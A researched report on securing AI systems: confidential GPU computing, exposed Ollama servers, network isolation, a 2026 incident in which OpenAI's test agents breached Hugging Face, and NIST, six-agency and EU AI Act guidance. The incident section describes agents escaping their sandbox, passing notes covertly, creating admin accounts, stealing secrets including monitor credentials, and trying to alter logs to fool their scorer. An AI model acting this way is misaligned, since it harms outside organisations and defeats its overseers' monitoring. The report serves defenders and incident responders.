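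Most of NVIDIA's system is closed to outsiders. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of its design for the H100, an earlier GPU, from patents and intercepted messages between its parts. The processor and the GPU agree on secret keys when they start. Each then encrypts or signs the data it sends through a shared area of memory that the host can read.

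Attestation then shows that the GPU is genuine and runs approved software:

1. NVIDIA gives each GPU a unique secret key during manufacture, along with a certificate that NVIDIA has signed.
2. A checking program in the confidential virtual machine fetches the chain of certificates. It verifies the signatures against its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate and asks NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked.
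3. The GPU sends a signed report containing hashes of its firmware and settings.
4. The checking program compares the hashes with reference values from NVIDIA.
5. If everything matches, the user can allow the GPU to start work.

The retailer could keep its weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine that passes both this check and a similar one for the main processor.

Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell does, unlike the previous generation, the H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also describe data in Blackwell's memory as encrypted. But according to *CloakLM* (2026), Blackwell only controls who may read the memory and stores the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them at every use would be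 too slow. The difference matters mainly if an attacker can open the chip's package and tap the memory inside. NVIDIA doesn't claim to stop this attack, and Gu and colleagues think it would probably destroy the chip.

Gu and colleagues found smaller leaks on the H100. The system encrypted the contents of commands to the GPU but left most of the accompanying data readable, so the host could see what kind of operation was running. The host might also be able to reorder or repeat commands. The duration of large transfers revealed something about their size. The researchers also read the GPU's control registers from the host. Protection hid almost all of them, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA hasn't published what most registers do. The researchers did not examine one of the six data routes because its software is closed. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

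A more serious weakness is in the main processor. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With those keys, an attacker could make an unprotected machine pass as a confidential one, and it passed NVIDIA's check too. The team also extracted secret keys from a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

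Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. As a precaution, customers can accept only processors they know are in a secure data centre. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a dishonest remote administrator, but customers still have to trust anyone who can open the server.

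It also doesn't protect the retailer from its own software. An intruder who uses a security flaw to take control of the serving program can read the weights inside the confidential virtual machine and send them out, so the limits on outgoing traffic are still necessary.

### AI servers left open to the internet

Many people run AI servers with no network boundary around them. Ollama is free software for running language models on one's own hardware. By default it accepts connections only from the same computer, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. Several groups have counted the open servers, and their counts differ widely.

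| Count by | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS, with the internet scanning company Censys | Repeated scans over 293 days | 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries |
| Censys | Search that left out likely decoys, apparently in September 2025 | About 10,600 services |
| Cisco Talos | Search with Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, in September 2025 | 1,139 hosts |
| insecurestack, a newsletter | The same Shodan search in April 2026 | Over 25,000 hosts |

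The highest figure includes every host that was open at any time in nearly ten months. SentinelLABS saw 36% of them only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Home internet connections often change addresses, so the total may also count some computers several times.

Censys' *Ollama Drama* shows how much honeypots can distort a count of servers. Honeypots are fake servers that security researchers set up to attract and study attackers. Over 70% of the apparent Ollama hosts on Amazon's network offered at least 49 different services each, which is unusual for a real server. On the next largest network, no host offered more than 26. Censys therefore excluded every host with more than 45 services, which will also have removed any real servers with that many.

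The Shodan figures suggest rapid growth, but the search engine's indexing was improving over the same period. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, from the newsletter insecurestack, acknowledges this and argues that better indexing can't explain a 22-fold increase. This is plausible, though nobody has measured how much of the increase is due to better indexing.

More than 48% of the hosts in the long scan advertised that they could use tools. SentinelLABS considers open servers with this feature the most severe risk it found, because a stranger's prompt could trigger real actions or retrieve internal documents. But a server may advertise the feature because its model supports it, even if nobody has connected a tool.

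All four counts cover only servers running Ollama, so they don't measure how many training clusters are exposed. A default-deny rule would have prevented the exposure of a company's servers, even if an employee changed the setting. It is less likely to help home users, and 56% of the hosts were on the kind of network that consumer internet providers run.

### What isolation costs researchers

Confidential computing can have little effect on speed if engineers configure it well. Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads on the same Blackwell machine with protection on and off. Well-configured language models lost about 1–3% of their speed, while standard software settings led to losses of 30–40%. Training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%, because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

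The large slowdown with standard settings occurs because each instruction a program sends to the GPU travels over an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a simplified test with about 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.41 times as long when the program sent the instructions one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them together. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, measured speed but did not test security. They also left out the time needed for attestation and start-up.

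Confidential mode also switches off detailed measurements of GPU activity, because an attacker could learn secrets from them. Engineers can still see that a training run is slow but may have trouble finding out why. If the problem also occurs on an unprotected machine with public data, they could look for the cause there.

Network isolation probably slows work down more than encryption does. A researcher who could otherwise install a new library in a minute may have to wait for someone to approve it, and she may need several libraries in a day. The refund agent uses the same few packages for months, so the retailer can give it a read-only package store with little delay.

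Anthropic's safety roadmap suggests that this is hard for a large developer. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to find out how much they would reduce productivity, but it published no figures. It plans to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. These systems are probably easier to isolate than research systems because their software changes less often and most of what has to go in and out is text.

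A developer can reduce the burden of segmentation by reserving the strictest isolation for weight storage and for agents that run untrusted code. Researchers working with public data and small models can have more freedom, as long as their machines have no route into the stricter zones. They will still ask for exceptions. Each one adds to the list of allowed connections and should have an expiry date, because people rarely report that they no longer need an exception.

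## How were the intrusions of 2026 noticed and stopped?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies have published accounts of what they saw and did, so the case is unusually well documented.

The dates below come from OpenAI and from Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, who summarises Hugging Face's own timeline.

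| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees agents using the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and let the test continue | |
| 5 July | Opens a security incident | |
| 7 July | Resumes its hacking tests | |
| 11 July | | Agents enter production systems |
| 13 July | | Cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | | Discloses the intrusion |
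| 19 July | Receives another alert and starts stopping the tests | |
| 20 July | Recognises its own agents as the source | |
| 21 July | Says so publicly | |

### What the agents reached

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and verified that its published software was clean. It later identified five customer datasets that the agents had read, with names and files that suggested a connection to the hacking test. According to the Hugging Face account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer records the agents read were technical data about searches.

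The figure of five datasets understates the intrusion because it covers only customers' content. OpenAI says its agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, according to Dubach, but the agents read one stored item that held 136 keys.

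Dubach also warns that the agents could make changes, even though no altered software shipped. They had write permissions and changed a private code repository, but the change never reached production. Similarly, Hugging Face found no bulk copying from its databases, but that finding covers only the logs and machines the company examined.

OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. In its research systems, however, the agents gained administrator access to a cluster, a group of machines that share work, and read 956 stored secrets.

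### How Hugging Face noticed

A large company's security tools produce more warnings than its staff can read. Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort its warnings, discovered the intrusion by connecting several signals. An unusual login on one machine and an odd request on another may each look harmless, but together they are suspicious. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for an alert.

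The system detected the intrusion, but according to the training site TryHackMe, it apparently didn't rate the alert as critical or page the staff on call, which delayed the response. This account is consistent with Hugging Face's list of improvements, which includes paging someone within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had entered on a Saturday, and the company cut them off on the Monday.

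SANS also recommends planting fake credentials and machines, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. No employee or program has a reason to use a fake credential, so an alarm from one is rarely false. OpenAI is adding similar traps to its research systems.

### Reading 17,000 log entries

After cutting off the agents, Hugging Face had to find out what they had done. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of recovered actions for each day from 9 to 13 July. The total is 17,613, including 7,677 on 11 July. At one minute per action, reviewing them all would take one person about 294 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

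Hugging Face gave the log to analysis agents built on a language model. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first sent the log to leading models hosted by other companies, but those companies' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

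Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, and adds that it isn't arguing against safety filters. A firm that can't afford the hardware could instead use verified access, such as the tier Anthropic offers for incident response. It would need approval in advance, though, and its logs would still go to an outside company.

The analysis can also go wrong. SANS reports that the log contained the agents' long monologues and test code that resembled malware, so a reader could easily reconstruct an attack that never happened. An attacker could also write a prompt injection into a log, so the analysis agents should be able to read the log but not change accounts or machines.

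The log also has to be trustworthy. OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of their own actions to deceive the program that scored their tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. The retailer can get the same protection by immediately sending each log entry to storage that the logged program can't edit.

### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging notes with other agents through the company's package mirror, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a scan of the internal network. Staff correctly traced it to the hacking test and decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports.

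The incident of 5 July began with an outage, which the agents had caused by overloading the mirror. Staff investigating it found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the mirror offline, removed a password that many tests shared, blocked the vulnerable functions and built a new mirror. But the leaders did not know how significant the agents' exchange of notes was. They treated the problem as a flaw in the mirror, repaired it and let the tests resume, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

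On 19 July another alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours the agents read the 956 secrets, which included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

OpenAI still didn't know that it was connected to the intrusion at Hugging Face. It had contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. (Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives the date as 16 July.) On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, and had found the address of OpenAI's mirror while investigating. The companies identified the source only by combining their evidence.

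OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes part of the delay to missing monitoring. The company already had chain-of-thought monitors, in which a second model reads the reasoning an agent writes as it works, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

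That claim needs some caution because OpenAI tuned its monitoring, for its investigation, to the behaviour seen in this incident. If the current monitors benefited from that tuning, they may do worse on an unfamiliar incident. An earlier page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June nobody did.

OpenAI's new rule addresses this more directly. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The new rule will be hard to keep if false alarms are common, since each one may halt expensive work. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate.

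### What is done and what is promised

Hugging Face reported its measures on 16 July and OpenAI described most of its own on 26 August.

| Company | Measure | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Close the flaws that let the agents in | Done |
| Hugging Face | Rebuild the compromised machines | Done |
| Hugging Face | Replace the affected credentials | Done, with a wider precautionary replacement under way |
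| Hugging Face | Stricter admission rules on its clusters | Done |
| Hugging Face | Page staff within minutes of a serious alert | Done |
| OpenAI | Block the hacking test | Done |
| OpenAI | Reinstall compromised machines | Done for the known ones, with a full rebuild of the cluster started |
| OpenAI | Monitor the reasoning of capable models in training and tests that use tools | Required, with some work still paused until it meets the new controls |
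| OpenAI | Halt all workloads of one type, agent or task across the company | In development |
| OpenAI | Stop tests automatically if paged staff don't respond | In development |

Admission rules are checks that a cluster runs before starting a new program. For example, they can block a program that requests access to the files of the machine it runs on.

OpenAI's technical report lists the tool for halting whole classes of workload under "Changes made", but says the company is still developing it. The report describes fully automatic shutdown for severe problems only as an end goal.

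Outsiders have checked little of this. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. It also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its agents' behaviour, but only from 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). That period starts after the missed warnings and ends before the alert of 19 July, so it leaves out most of OpenAI's response.

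### Replacing credentials

After an intrusion, a firm should first cut off the intruder's access, then rebuild the machines from a copy it knows to be clean, and only then issue new credentials. If it issues them while the intruder still controls a machine that uses them, the intruder can read them too.

Signing keys need particular care because a service uses them to create tokens. Someone who has copied a key can make new tokens even after the firm cancels the old ones. OpenAI experienced this on 19 July, when agents using a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this, so OpenAI also had to find and replace what those agents had taken.

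The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) attributes the successful response to replacing credentials en masse, replacing machines instead of repairing them, and using AI to reconstruct events. The alliance, an industry body, published it on 27 July, a month before OpenAI's technical report. SANS agrees about rebuilding machines, since a clean copy is safe even if investigators have misunderstood how the attack worked.

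A firm with thousands of permanent keys may not know where they all are. If it uses credentials that expire within an hour, like SPIRE's, it has much less to track down.

### Stopping a whole class of workload

Stopping one agent in July would have achieved little. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged notes and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Each agent belonged to a separate test run, and any still running could use what the others had found.

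An emergency shutdown therefore has to stop every running copy and prevent new ones from starting. OpenAI stopped the active tests, prevented the test from launching again and initially blocked all outgoing connections from its research sandboxes. Staff also deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July the company reported that it had shut down every workload using the family of models behind the attack. On 29 July it found one more saved version, which had been receiving little traffic.

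That was ten days after the alert, which suggests that knowing what is running is the difficult part. A firm can prepare by labelling every workload with its model, task and owner, and practising shutting down everything that shares a label. During such a drill, the retailer might find that its newsletter program stops along with the refund agent because someone gave both the same label.

Responders should also preserve evidence before deleting anything. OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials in files it had preserved from the agents' outside account. Without those files, it might have taken longer to recognise its own agents.

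### Other agents that reached real systems

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed misconfigured test environments. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breached outside systems in January, according to the security firm Security Arsenal (2026).

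If a test environment is connected to the internet by mistake, a simple check before each run can find the connection. That check would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which got out through unknown flaws in the package mirror. But OpenAI had also made the escape easier by choosing to use a shared password and to give the mirror internet access.

These incidents prove that agents can break into real companies without anyone directing them to, and they show which controls failed in particular cases. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody outside the companies knows how many comparable tests they ran. Four breaches would be a rate of 0.4% in 1,000 tests but 0.0004% in a million. Dubach makes the same point about the Hugging Face case, where a very capable model worked with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's later experiments found that its normal product settings could cut the tendency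 to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

Disclosure counts are a poor way to compare developers, since a company that searches its old logs carefully will find more cases than one that doesn't look. Anthropic's January breach became public about eight months later, so other cases from this year may still become public.

It is also unclear whether the same defences would catch a deliberate attacker. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents tried to deceive human reviewers, rather than the automatic scoring. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A criminal's agents might produce fewer signals, or wait until Hugging Face had stopped looking.

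## What do governments and standards bodies ask for, and what is in use?

OpenAI and Hugging Face chose their repairs after an intrusion exposed missing controls. A firm that hasn't had an intrusion can start from the lists of controls published by governments and standards bodies. Most of these lists are advice, and the main binding rules are in the European Union's AI Act.

### NIST's control overlays

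NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for any computer system. NIST also publishes baselines, which are ready-made selections from the catalogue. The moderate baseline is meant for systems whose failure would do serious harm.

A control overlay adapts such a selection to one technology. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls with supplemental guidance. Someone writing one for AI works roughly like this:

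1. Take a general control from the catalogue.
2. Decide which parts of the AI system it applies to, and at which stage.
3. Fill in what the catalogue leaves blank, such as how often to scan for weaknesses.
4. Add guidance, or further controls, where the baseline doesn't cover a risk of AI.

NIST's draft outline of January 2026 adds guidance to control AC-06, Least Privilege. The control is in the moderate baseline, so a firm that follows that baseline should already be applying it to its staff and servers. NIST adds that the control applies at every stage of a model's life, and suggests giving each training pipeline, query-answering service and monitoring agent its own unique identity. Each account should have access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST also expects these permissions to change over time, and links the control to two entries in its taxonomy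 of attacks.

The retailer's training job would therefore have its own account, which could only read the approved claims data and the starting model and save candidate models. The program that watches the live model's error rate would have a different account, with no access to the training data. This separation is sensible, but the guidance only asks organisations to "consider" assigning separate identities, so an auditor could hardly fail a firm that considered it and decided against it.

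The outline works through 11 controls as examples. Five are in the moderate baseline, and the other six would be new to a firm that had followed only the baseline. NIST doesn't change the text of any of the 11 requirements. For vulnerability scanning, it fills in the blank for frequency: at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets. For the other ten, it only adds explanation. NIST lists 48 more candidates, including differential privacy, provenance and dividing a system into partitions.

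One of the six additions, SC-07(10), is meant to prevent data from leaving the system. NIST applies it to deployment and maintenance but not to training, because it assumes that leaks may do less harm during training and that ordinary IT methods may prevent them. This assumption is weak for a developer of large models, because a thief can copy the weights as easily before release as after. The outline focuses mainly on information that leaks through the model's answers.

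The overlays also assume that the firm already has a security programme and the moderate baseline in place. A small retailer without either would have to start with the baseline.

### Five use cases and one outline

The project covers five use cases, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes:

- Generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- Predictive AI, such as a classifier that screens job applications
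- A single agent
- Several agents working together
- Developers of AI

The retailer would need at least two of these overlays, one for its predictive fraud classifier and one for its refund agent. NIST intends firms to combine them.

Progress has been slow. NIST first aimed to release a public draft for one use case early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released the annotated outline, for predictive AI only. It then planned full drafts of the overview and the predictive overlay by the end of June, further drafts through 2026 and 2027, and final versions in 2027 if it had the resources. But NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the August 2025 concept paper and the January outline as of its 20 October 2026 update.

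NIST also renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in that update, because an executive order of 29 September directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST did not change its earlier documents, so a reader searching for the overlays needs both names.

A firm that uses agents has no NIST overlay to follow yet, only a planned volume and the separate concept paper on agent identity.

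### The six agencies' guidance on agents

Six national cyber agencies published more detailed advice in May 2026. They were the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US agencies CISA and NSA, and the national centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks of agents into five kinds and illustrates each with an invented case.

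| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then changes contracts and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | The system is badly set up from the start | A support agent checks permissions only at start-up, and an intruder exploits the old approval |
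| Behaviour | An agent does something harmful that its designers did not expect | An update agent deletes firewall logs because a dishonest employee asked it to "clean up" |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | Planning agents pass a vague task back and forth until the system runs short of resources |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace an action to its cause | Several agents handle a payment, and the logs don't show which one made the mistake |

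The agencies' general advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad access. They also advise organisations to ask whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since dropping the task may be safer. Read literally, this advice rules out the retailer's refund agent, which reads customers' private mail and pays out money. The retailer could comply by having the agent only draft refunds for a person to send.

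However, in the same document the agencies explain how to approve high-stakes actions, with several agents agreeing first and a person then consenting. They presumably expect some organisations to ignore the first piece of advice. Agreement between agents is a weaker check than it looks, because the same malicious email may manipulate two agents built on the same model.

On identity, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners ask for the following:

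- Each agent has its own cryptographic identity, with keys or certificates that no other agent uses.
- A trusted registry lists every agent and its role. Services refuse any agent or key that isn't listed, and administrators regularly compare the registry with the agents that are actually running.
- Agents use mutual TLS for every call to another agent or to a service.
- An agent gives fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before each privileged call.

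The comparison with running agents is perhaps the most useful of these. A reliable list of running agents might have helped OpenAI find the last version of the model behind the July attack sooner.

The agencies recommend mutual TLS partly for non-repudiation, but it isn't enough for that. It lets the order database verify which agent is connected, but it doesn't produce a signature on each request that an outsider could check a year later. The agent has to sign each request to provide that evidence. The agencies recommend signed commands too, but as a separate measure.

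The agencies want credentials that expire when the job is complete, instead of permanent secrets. High-impact actions should need just-in-time credentials, and an agent given extra rights for part of a task should lose them as soon as that part is finished. The agencies don't set time limits. An agent that answers email all day has no obvious end to its job, so the retailer would have to treat each refund as a separate job or choose a limit, such as an hour.

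On segmentation, they advise separating high-risk agents into their own domains and running agents where they can't write to the logs. A person should review an agent's request to delete logs before it is carried out. They also suggest human approval for outgoing network connections where a mistake would do serious harm. The refund agent contacts the payment provider hundreds of times a day, so a fixed list of allowed destinations would work better there than human approval.

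The guidance that CISA (2026) announced as "actionable recommendations" contains more than 100 of them. Each is actionable, but the guidance doesn't rank them or give figures for how much each reduces the risk, so it offers a firm with two security engineers little help in deciding where to begin.

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA added ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent under training or testing gets around its operator's controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, one step is to confirm that agents are contained before they resume work. OpenAI had not confirmed this when it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

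### Duties under the EU AI Act

Unlike this advice, the AI Act is binding. It has separate security rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models.

High-risk systems include those used in fields such as employment, education, migration, biometrics and access to essential services. Under Article 15, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, they must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider has to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for

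- data poisoning,
- poisoning of pre-trained components,
- adversarial examples,
- confidentiality attacks, and
- flaws in the model.

Prompt injection isn't named, but the general duty seems wide enough to cover it.

The law doesn't prescribe a method or a detection rate. Solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". This wording can still apply as technology changes, but it could also allow a provider to rely on weak evidence, such as a detector tested only on attackers who didn't know about it. Article 15 doesn't mention adaptive attacks, so regulators or standards bodies will have to decide whether such a test is enough.

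These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The delay covers most of the high-risk obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

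The retailer's refund classifier probably isn't high-risk. If the retailer trained a similar model to screen job applicants, that model would fall under the employment category, and Article 15 would apply to it from December 2027.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that their failures could affect the whole EU market or society. Their providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, as quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

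The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic, although the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* notes that this threshold is under review. A common rule of thumb puts the number at

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where training tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on a tenth as much text would take about 4 × 10²², far below it.

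"Adequate" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate". Until a harmonised standard exists, providers can rely on the safety and security chapter of a code of practice to show that they comply. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support a law.

### The ETSI baseline, and what is binding

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has a technical committee on securing AI. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* is European Standard EN 304 223. The six agencies list it as further reading, along with the UK government's code of practice for the cyber security of AI.

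A standard of this kind is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. For example, the retailer could write it into its contract with the company that supplies its language model. A European Standard is not automatically a harmonised one, so following it doesn't necessarily satisfy the AI Act.

| Document | Status | Whom it concerns | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding law | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
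| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding law | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way to show compliance with Article 55 | The same providers | Until a harmonised standard exists |
| ETSI baseline | Voluntary standard | Anyone who adopts it | Published |
| NIST overlays | Voluntary | Users and developers of AI | Outline only; final versions planned for 2027 |
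| Six-agency guidance | Advice | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | May 2026 |
| NIST, NSA and CISA incident practices | Voluntary | Developers of the most capable models | October 2026 |

### How many organisations have these controls?

Neither the six agencies nor NIST's outline gives figures on how many organisations have the recommended controls in place. The nearest evidence is counts of what researchers can see from outside, such as the scans of live MCP servers. Those scans counted servers, so they don't show what share of companies protect their important systems. Outsiders also can't scan for controls such as just-in-time access or a second approver.

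Some of the outside counts come only from companies that sell a remedy. Lasso Security and GitGuardian produced the figures on leaked Hugging Face tokens, and Astrix produced the figure for long-lived secrets in open-source MCP servers. The numbers may still be accurate, but these companies benefit when the problem looks large, and they choose what to count.

Information about controls inside a company has to come from the company, and the answer depends heavily on the question. Suppose a survey asks 100 firms, each running 50 AI agents, "Do your AI agents have their own identities?" Eighty firms answer yes, but on average only 10 of their 50 agents have one. At the other 20 firms, no agent does. The headline figure would be 80%, although only 800 of the 5,000 agents, or 16%, have their own identity. Asking what share of agents have one would give a far more useful figure, provided each firm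 keeps a register from which to answer.

The choice of firms matters as much. If a vendor surveys its own customers, it will find the control in use more often than is usual, because those firms have already bought it. If it surveys visitors to its website, it may find the control less often, because people looking for a product often lack one. Before relying on any percentage, a buyer should check the number of organisations surveyed, how they were chosen, the exact question and who paid for the survey.
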